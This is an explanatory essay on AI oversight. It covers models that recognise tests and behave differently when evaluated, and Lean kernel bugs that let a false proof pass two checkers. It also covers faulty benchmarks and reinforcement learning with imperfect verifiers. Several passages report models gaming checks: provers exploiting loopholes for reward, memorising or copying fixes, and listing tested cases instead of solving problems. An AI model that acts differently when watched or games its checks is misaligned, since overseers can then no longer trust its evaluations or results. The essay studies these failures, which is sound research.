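Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. OpenAI researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Yet they respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test.

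Someone who expected models to behave better when tested could give up that hypothesis or blame the measure. Some evidence supports blaming the measure. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about doing so, and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model trying to resist such instructions might well treat a genuine warning as a trick. But nobody assigned these guesses at random, and a clearer warning could have produced both the right guess and the right behaviour. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help to rank models even though it misstated how often they misbehave.

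Correcting for a model's recognition of tests would require knowing how often it happens, and different measures give conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, by the UK's AI Security Institute. The newer model identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5%, but mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3%, down from 11.0%. An overseer who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was easier to test.

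Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's tools linked a concrete choice the model made to an internal sign that it recognised the test. The figures for three earlier models were 32–36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate whether recognition made the choices better or worse, or by how much, and without that estimate a reader cannot adjust the audit's results. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

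More realistic tests would help, and OpenAI builds some from real conversations with the identifying details removed. But another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal that the setting is artificial. OpenAI also finds that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next, so an experiment that settled a question about an old model may not settle it for a new one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

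## Does a proof checker remove the fallible supervisor?

A valid proof stays valid regardless of who wrote it or why, whereas a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. A supervisor who demands a proof with each answer therefore doesn't need to know whether the model is honest. Someone still has to check the proof, and human referees can miss mistakes, which is why Hales's team had a computer check the proof of the Kepler conjecture. A program that never accepted a bad proof would be a supervisor that never approved a wrong answer, at least for questions whose answers can be proved.

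### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of the proof assistant Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

The user writes a formal statement in a language where every symbol has one exact meaning. A person or an AI model then supplies a proof, which Lean turns into a proof object, a complete record of the reasoning. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step in this object follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Most users build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

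In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P and a proof of Q. The proof object for "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in reverse order. The kernel checks that the first item returned is a proof of Q and the second is a proof of P, so it would reject a function that returned the pair unchanged. The result of this check doesn't depend on who wrote the function or how confident they were.

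The parts of Lean that help people find proofs can contain mistakes without doing much harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. De Moura (2026) points out in *The State of Lean* that users can also export a proof and run it through a separate checker.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7. Mathematicians have been trying to prove it since the eighteenth century. Suppose that somebody formalizes it like this:

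for every even n > 2, there are primes p and q such that n − p − q = 0.

In ordinary arithmetic this is the same claim, since n − p − q = 0 exactly when n = p + q. But Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) have no negatives, so Lean returns 0 when a subtraction would go below zero. For example, 2 − 3 is 0. The formula therefore holds whenever p + q is at least n. For n = 10 we can choose p = 11 and q = 2, because 10 − 11 is 0 and 0 − 2 is 0. The proof needs only Euclid's result that there are arbitrarily large primes. The kernel would be right to accept it, because the formal statement is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

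### Duhem's bundle, with better parts

An accepted proof supports the claim that somebody cares about only if several other things hold:

- The informal problem is well posed and contains no mistake.
- The formal statement means the same as the informal one.
- The axioms don't contradict each other, and the proof uses no extra ones.
- The kernel accepts only proofs that follow the rules.
- The checking procedure really did put this proof of this statement through the kernel.

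This is one of Duhem's bundles, so a later counterexample to a theorem with an accepted proof would not by itself show which member was false. But some members are far more reliable than others. Suppose, for illustration, that the translation fails 1 time in 20, the procedure 1 in 1,000, the kernel 1 in 10,000 and the axioms 1 in a million, and that each kind of failure is equally likely to let a false claim through. If the informal problem is sound, the error is then in the translation about 98% of the time, whereas Duhem's physicists could seldom identify one assumption as so much more likely to be false than the rest.

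The axioms are easy to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists Mathlib's three axioms as propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. Anyone can declare another axiom, even the theorem they want to prove, but Lean will list every axiom a theorem depends on.

The procedure needs more care. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear to succeed although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI theorem prover, benefited from it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The failure rate measured on proofs by honest mathematicians may therefore be much lower than the rate for proofs by such a system.

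Verified software has similar limits. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million automated test runs on a compression program with Lean proofs. The runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found a crash in a part without proofs and a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

### An audit of formal benchmarks

Researchers measure AI provers on collections of formal problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five of these collections, several of which have more than one version. They examined 13 versions containing 10,318 problems in total, counting a problem once for each version it appeared in.

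They wrote programs that search each statement for known hazards, such as division by a quantity that might be zero. When a program finds one, it tries to prove that the hazard can't arise, and reports it only if this attempt fails. Other programs look for values that make the statement false, or for assumptions that can't all be true together.

The audit produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that someone should look again. Only 398 are certified, meaning a machine can confirm the fault. Half of those (199) concern the use of axioms in one collection, ProverBench, and another 79 are counterexamples. These counts are not error rates, because some problems are repeated and one problem can produce several findings. The full version of FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 certified findings among 5,560 problems.

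One fault turned a difficult olympiad problem into a trivial one. The problem concerns an infinite sequence of letters that repeats with a smallest period N. To express "smallest", the formal version included the assumption that the sequence does not repeat with any period less than N. This ruled out a period of zero, but every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places. No sequence could satisfy the assumptions, so any conclusion followed from them. The maintainers of the collection have since corrected the fault.

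Sometimes the mistake is in the informal problem. A problem in ProverBench asks for a proof that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x.

For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the original equation 28 and the right side 40. Whoever wrote the problem had swapped x and u, so even a perfect translation of it would have been false. With u + x√3 instead, n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

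These programs can't detect a statement that is true and provable but means something other than what its author intended. To find such statements, Ammanamanchi and colleagues showed language models the informal and formal versions side by side and asked whether the two differed in a particular way. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. They recommend using models to flag suspicious statements and leaving the final decision to people, which means the process still relies on a fallible supervisor, who checks statements instead of proofs.

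Faulty statements can also make AI provers' scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements with certified faults that made them impossible to prove, and neither prover solved any. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements have the opposite effect. The provers' success rates fell on a version of another collection in which people had repaired the weakened statements.

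### Why a solved problem can be suspicious

Mistakes that weaken a statement affect a larger share of accepted proofs than of problems, because weaker statements are easier to prove. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formalized research problems are too weak, and that a prover solves 2% of the faithful ones and 60% of the weak ones. It will solve 19 faithful problems and 30 weak ones, so 61% of its accepted proofs will be proofs of the wrong statement. If the original problems were easier and it solved 60% of both kinds, the figure would be only 5%. We should therefore doubt the translation more when the problem is harder.

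Something like this happened with Problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős intended until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it. A proof can therefore give evidence about the translation as well as the mathematics, if somebody examines it.

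Careful reading beforehand would also help. If readers had caught nine in ten of the 50 weak statements, the prover would have solved three weak statements and the same 19 faithful ones, and the share of proofs of the wrong statement would have fallen from 61% to 14%.

### Reading 170 lines instead of 35,600

Checking a statement usually takes much less reading than checking its proof. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that ran from June 2024 to July 2025. A Fourier series represents a repeating function as a sum of waves. In 1966 Lennart Carleson proved that, for a large class of functions, this sum approaches the function's value at almost every point as we add more waves. His proof is famously hard. The project formalized a far-reaching generalization of the theorem and derived a classical version from it.

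The finished project had about 35,600 lines of code. A single file of 170 lines contained the statements of the main theorems and all the new definitions they depend on. Someone who understands that file and trusts the definitions in Mathlib knows what the project proved without reading the other 99.5% of the code.

Carleson's theorem covers square-integrable functions, which can have jumps, but the formal classical theorem has a short condition that restricts it to continuous functions. Becker and colleagues state this restriction openly, but someone who heard only that Carleson's theorem had passed the kernel might apply it to a function with jumps.

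To test a statement beyond reading it, Becker and colleagues suggest proving basic facts about each new definition, ideally enough of them that no other definition would fit. They also count the classical theorem as some evidence that they stated the general one correctly. If the general theorem had contradictory assumptions, like those in the olympiad problem, nobody could have applied it to ordinary functions. But the classical theorem would still follow from a general theorem somewhat narrower than they intended.

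They also ran comparator, a tool that checks whether the theorem a project proves matches the one in its file of statements, even if the code is written to disguise a difference. They call this the "gold standard" for verification.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof that he had produced with the help of AI. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it.

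Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the release note from the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. A specially constructed file could therefore make it accept a proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture or its negation. Comparator didn't catch Kumar's proof, because the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Someone else had independently reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had only just fixed it.

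*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes from de Moura's account of the episode. De Moura writes that on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

Six days earlier, they had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes this bug as less serious, because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and comparator was not affected. AI systems that help developers find such bugs could also help attackers.

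Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for having several kernels, that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument when errors are accidental. If two checkers each wrongly accept one in 10,000 flawed proofs, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in 100 million. But Kumar did not submit a flawed proof at random. Someone searching for a flawed proof that passes both checkers needs only one usable bug in each, however rarely ordinary proofs trigger those bugs.

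Before anyone examined the disproof, the Collatz conjecture might have been false or the proof might have exploited bugs, and each hypothesis predicted that both checkers would accept it. Running the same versions again would not have changed the odds. The tie was transient because the proof remained available, so people could read it, simplify it and run it through corrected checkers. After any kernel fix, we can also recheck every proof that somebody has kept, whereas we can't ask a referee to repeat a judgment from ten years ago with one mistaken belief removed.

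*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that anyone who reviewed this disproof, including Claude, could find the cheat. It also notes that Kumar had used the disproof to publicise his company, whose own checker comes with a proof of correctness. The post offers a bet that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. The tie created by such a proof could last much longer, but it would still be transient if someone could eventually find the bug.

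### Seventeen million lines that nobody has read

AI systems now produce proofs of major results, and mathematicians rely on Lean to check them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI had written the results in full in Lean. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof's logic was sound but mathematicians were debating whether it answered the original question. Checking the proof with another kernel could not resolve that debate. Computational Complexity reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had announced related work with Levent Alpöge, held back a further result because Lean had not finished checking it.

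On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Lean can confirm that a file proves the claim written in it, but not that this claim is the Riemann hypothesis.

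A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Their checks covered most of the bundle:

- **Translation.** Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
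- **Axioms.** Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems used only the three standard ones.
- **Kernel.** Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.
- **Procedure.** The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so no code in the original files could interfere.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that some of the extra checks, including a second pass by Lean's own kernel over the whole export, were still running on 22 November. A formal proof that a checker is correct is strong evidence, but a program still has to check that proof, and a person still has to read its definition of "incorrect".

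It helped that Mathlib's definition predated the proof, so Alpöge and Claude did not have to write their own. One participant in a discussion archived by the Lean community recommends giving provers fixed statements that rely only on Mathlib, for a similar reason. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also checked whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good test of the translation because a mistake in Mathlib's definition would probably not appear in the same form in the equivalent statements.

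By early December, no human yet fully understood the proof, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had published a short account of the ideas, but he warned that the part about Claude's contributions came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". The kernel checked the Lean files but not that summary, so the explanation could be wrong even if the proof is correct. Mathematicians have to work through the explanation themselves to find out whether it is right.

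They had more evidence in August, when Claude found a smaller result about the same function. Anthropic had two of its mathematicians examine the argument while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version, which passed comparator. Mathematics that an AI system writes only in prose is checked only by human readers. A confident, fluent argument may then mislead a referee, just as a fluent answer about drugs misleads the reviewer.

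The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from before AI. The waiting period may still help mathematicians understand the proof, even if it adds little evidence that the proof is correct.

Formal checking is also becoming much faster. De Moura told Superinteressante that Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem and laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help. Months later, AI did it in 11 days. At that speed, formal checking could provide evidence for many results that now depend on referees.

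### What returns to the supervisor

Suppose a student writes a program that recommends doses of a drug, along with a Lean proof that the program never recommends more than 40 milligrams a day. Lean checks the proof, so no reviewer needs to. But whether 40 milligrams is safe for someone taking a second drug depends on facts about patients. A formal proof of safety would need an assumption about how fast the body removes each drug. If the second drug slows the removal of the first and the assumption ignores this, the proof remains valid but the patient may come to harm.

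Even for purely mathematical questions, somebody has to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant, and they can make the same mistake repeatedly. A reader who doesn't know that Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero may approve the false version of Goldbach's conjecture and every other statement with the same error. More proofs of those statements or a better kernel would not reveal the error, but a warning from an automatic checker or a suspiciously easy proof might.

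In other cases, the reader understands the formal statement but the original question was vague. Someone who asks whether a fluid's motion can break down may not have considered whether an outside force is allowed. If the versions with and without a force both fit everything they had in mind, no proof can establish which one they meant, and they must decide which question they want answered.

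## Do test suites and answer checkers remove the fallible supervisor?

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct. Developers usually test a program by running it on some inputs and comparing its outputs with the ones they expect. Some mathematics problems have a short reference answer that a computer can compare with the student's. Like proof checkers, test suites and answer matchers are verifiers, which are programs that accept or reject an answer. Each one checks against a specification, which is a formal statement for a proof checker, a set of tests for a test suite and a reference answer for a matcher. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects.

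### Three tests and a wrong program

HumanEval is a widely used set of 164 short Python problems. One of them asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, in order and without repeats. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a solution by ChatGPT that sorted the shared elements but then turned them into a Python set, which does not preserve their order. Here are a correct expression and a simplified one with the same fault:

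```
sorted(set(a) & set(b))    # correct
list(set(a) & set(b))      # wrong
```

| List a | List b | Correct output | Wrong program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The first three rows are tests from HumanEval, and the wrong program passes them by luck. The usual version of Python orders a very small set of whole numbers by their remainders after division by eight. This puts 2, 3 and 4 in the right order, but it puts 8, which has remainder 0, before 1 and 6.

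The fourth test distinguishes these two programs, but other wrong programs can still pass all four tests. One could store the right outputs for the four tested inputs and return an empty list for everything else. Another could fail only on lists with more than a million elements. Indefinitely many programs agree on any finite set of tests and disagree elsewhere, just as infinitely many curves pass through any three points.

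Each of these ties is transient, because a right program and a wrong one give different outputs for at least one input. To break the tie, somebody has to try such an input and know what the output should be. Random inputs reveal common failures quickly but can miss rare ones. A program that fails on 1 input in 100 has about a 0.05% chance of passing 764 random tests, while one that fails on 1 input in 100,000 has about a 99% chance. To catch the rare failures, somebody has to think of the inputs that trigger them. A programmer who forgets that a list can be empty when writing a function may well forget it again when writing the tests.

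The expected output can also be wrong, because it is a label from a fallible supervisor even though a computer does the comparing. HumanEval's reference solution for a date-checking problem was meant to reject the 31st of April, June, September and November, but its author left out a pair of brackets, so it rejects the 31st of every month. None of the original tests exposed this. If someone had added a test for 31 December 1999 and taken the expected output from the reference solution, correct programs would have failed it. Liu and colleagues found defective reference solutions for 18 problems, 11% of the total.

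### Eighty times as many tests

Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions and increased the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. ChatGPT proposed about 30 inputs for each problem, and another program altered these slightly to produce about a thousand more. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% against 73.2%) but above it on the new ones (67.1% against 63.4%).

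The choice of added tests mattered more than their number. A small selection that ran every branch of the reference solutions lowered GPT-4's score only to 86.0%, with 11.3 tests per problem. A selection of tests that other models' wrong programs had failed lowered it to 78.7%, with 13.8 tests per problem. Known mistakes are therefore a good guide to which tests to write, as long as new models make similar mistakes.

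### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 20% of a student's programs are right, and that a suite passes 95% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 programs, 190 right ones and 240 wrong ones pass. The chance that a program is right, given that it passed, is

190 / (190 + 240) = 44%.

A failure is more informative. Ten right programs and 560 wrong ones fail, so fewer than 2% of the failing programs are right.

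The student could keep writing programs until one passes, but if the attempts are independent, the program that passes still has only a 44% chance of being right. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work showing that false positives limit how well this strategy can work, no matter how much computing power is used.

A second suite with the same error rates would raise the probability to 71%, but only if its errors were independent of the first suite's.

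### Right programs that fail

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real repairs to open-source Python software. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and must change the code to pass tests the model cannot see. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three experts reviewed each task to remove unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and serious faults were found in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required unstated details of the solution in 35.5% of the tasks, and checked for behaviour that the description did not specify in 18.8%. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a working repair that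 uses another name fails.

The audit covered tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the 500, and the tasks outside the audit may contain more. When a strong model fails one of these tasks, Duhem's question arises again, because either the program or the test could be wrong.

A pass can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized information from the software's release notes. A model is much more likely to pass such a task if it has seen the fix than if it is only good at programming, so a pass is stronger evidence of memorization than of skill.

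OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An audit of a verifier also depends on judgments that can be wrong, and in this one two reviews disagreed. After an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review by human engineers judged 249 broken. The reviews differed most over tests that were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%.

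*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests, memory and copying could each explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes.

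The same benchmark can be both too strict and too lenient. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan in which an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. When language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference solution, replacing false positives with false negatives.

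### When 12/36 is not 1/3

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. It can go wrong at any of these steps. For example, a matcher that does not reduce fractions will reject 12/36 when the reference is 1/3.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular matchers on the mathematical answers of a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on a difficult collection of problems they accepted only 78% of the right answers. In an audit by Xin that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

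*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which more than 38% of the responses a matcher rejected were correct. This figure depends on the student as well as the matcher. Suppose a matcher rejects 22% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. If half of the student's answers are correct, 18% of the rejected answers are correct. If the student improves until 80% of its answers are correct, that figure rises to 47% with the same matcher. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that matchers also make more mistakes on the complex problems that only advanced models can solve.

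### Training on a verifier's verdicts

Developers also use verifiers as supervisors. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the student writes several responses to each problem, and the verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards for the group more likely.

Let f be the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts and m the share of right responses that it rejects. On average, a right response earns 1 − m and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

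J = 1 − f − m,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores the response has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong responses earn more than right ones. The suite that passes 95% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.65, so the average advantage of a right program is 65% of what it would be with a perfect verifier.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how this affects learning. Let p be the probability that the student's response is wrong, η the size of the training steps and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, by which a common training method divides. In their simplified model, p changes at the rate

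dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

p falls towards zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero, and rises towards one if J is negative. For a student that gets 80% of its programs wrong, J/σ is 2.5 with a perfect verifier and about 1.3 with our suite, so learning starts at roughly half the speed. The equation also implies that a student that never gives a right answer cannot improve, because there are no right answers to reinforce.

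Accounts A and B of the drug reviewer both have a J of 0.6. Nobody could tell from the reviewer's labels how many approved answers were right, but if the errors are random, a student rewarded for approval would learn to give right answers under both accounts. The student only needs right answers to be rewarded more than wrong ones. Under the mirror image of A, J is −0.6 and the student would learn to give wrong answers.

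Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by training a small model on Python problems and flipping some of the rewards at random. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, random errors delay learning without changing where it ends, but a real training run has a limited budget and can end before the model catches up. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the small model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. They also describe a study in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts that such errors would only slow learning.

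If someone knows f and m, they can correct for random errors. Cai and colleagues replace each reward R with

(R − f) / J.

With our suite, a pass then earns 1.08 and a failure earns −0.46. Right programs earn 0.95 × 1.08 − 0.05 × 0.46 = 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0.30 × 1.08 − 0.70 × 0.46 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But we cannot work out f and m from the verdicts alone. Cai and colleagues' second method needs only m, which they estimate by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model that makes mistakes of its own.

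### The same error rate, a different outcome

These results assume that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right. Most test suites don't fit this assumption because they usually give the same verdict on the same program, so a wrong program that passes once will usually pass again.

Suppose our suite accepts 30% of wrong programs because those programs share a flaw that no test covers. These programs always pass, and all other wrong programs fail. The error rates are the same as before, and J is still 0.65. But a program with the untested flaw now earns 1, while a right program earns 0.95.

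In a simple model of training, each kind of program becomes more or less common in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average. The share of right programs first rises from 20% to about 40% as the programs that always fail disappear, then falls slowly towards zero as flawed programs replace right ones. The false-positive rate rises from 30% towards 100%, because the only wrong programs left are ones the suite accepts, and J falls from 0.65 to −0.05. If the suite never rejected a right program, right and flawed programs would both get a reward of 1, and the share of right programs would level off at 45%.

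Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this difference experimentally in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems and deliberately added errors to the verifier. Because a program can compute the exact answers to these problems, they could track the models' true accuracy alongside the reward the models received.

Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Consistent false negatives had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejected. The models recovered even in one case where the verifier at first rejected almost every right response. If a verifier rejected everything in some subject, a student would have nothing to learn from. Consistent false positives did more damage when the models could learn to produce the wrong responses that the verifier accepted.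 Accuracy sometimes stopped improving too early and sometimes collapsed. In one collapse reported by Gupta and Joshi, the model ended at 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate verifier.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start led to a worse result. The outcome depended more on how often the model already showed the behaviour that the verifier wrongly rewarded, and on whether that behaviour tended to accompany right or wrong answers. Common behaviours that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse, while common behaviours that accompanied right answers usually led to a plateau. Rare behaviours that accompanied wrong answers tended to die out.

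Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with an accurate one at regular intervals. When accuracy had only stalled, using the accurate verifier on every tenth step undid most of the harm. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the wrongly rewarded behaviour and learned to combine it with correct answers.

These experiments used one simple task and errors designed by the researchers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined errors already in a real suite of Python tests and found milder effects. Close to half of the reward that the faulty tests let through went to wrong programs. But Gupta and Joshi report that the errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20, and that false positives did not increase over 800 training steps. A test suite can therefore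 contain many errors that a student does not learn to exploit.

### Can a student game a verifiable reward?

Some researchers have described verifiable rewards as immune to gaming. Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies of verifier errors cites a survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that a student cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The review also cites the paper on the training method PRIME, which describes exact matching of answers as unhackable.

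Test suites and answer checkers partly remove the fallible supervisor. A fluent explanation might persuade a human reviewer, but it will not make a failing program pass. Answer matchers rarely accept a wrong answer, so they come close to removing the fallible supervisor for problems with one short answer and a correct reference. But a student can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a matcher that checks only the answer will reward that reasoning.

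The claim is much weaker for test suites. A student can get a wrong program accepted without tricking the compiler, as long as the program is wrong only where nobody tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Helff and colleagues of logic problems that ask for a general rule. The checker tested only whether the student's answer classified the given examples correctly. Trained models often listed each example's classification instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard problems. Their answers resemble the program that stores the right outputs for the tested inputs.

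An overseer may not notice this during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available in training are not enough, in general, to detect the wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and do not guarantee a way to reduce those answers without also losing right ones. For example, if our suite never rejects a right program, the reward will approach 1 whether the student's programs have become right or have acquired the untested flaw. The tie is permanent if the suite's verdicts are the only evidence, but becomes transient if somebody audits a sample of the accepted programs by other means. In the paper's experiments, training with partial audits produced fewer accepted errors and more right answers.

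### What a checker adds

Unlike a human reviewer, a checker can judge millions of answers at little cost and without fatigue. Anyone can read its tests and look for gaps. If a test is valid and its expected output is correct, a single failure proves that the program is wrong, whereas a reviewer may reject a correct program.

But consistency has a drawback, because a student can learn to rely on a flaw that the checker always misses. Gupta and Joshi note that in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model did not exploit one false positive that occurred only half the time.

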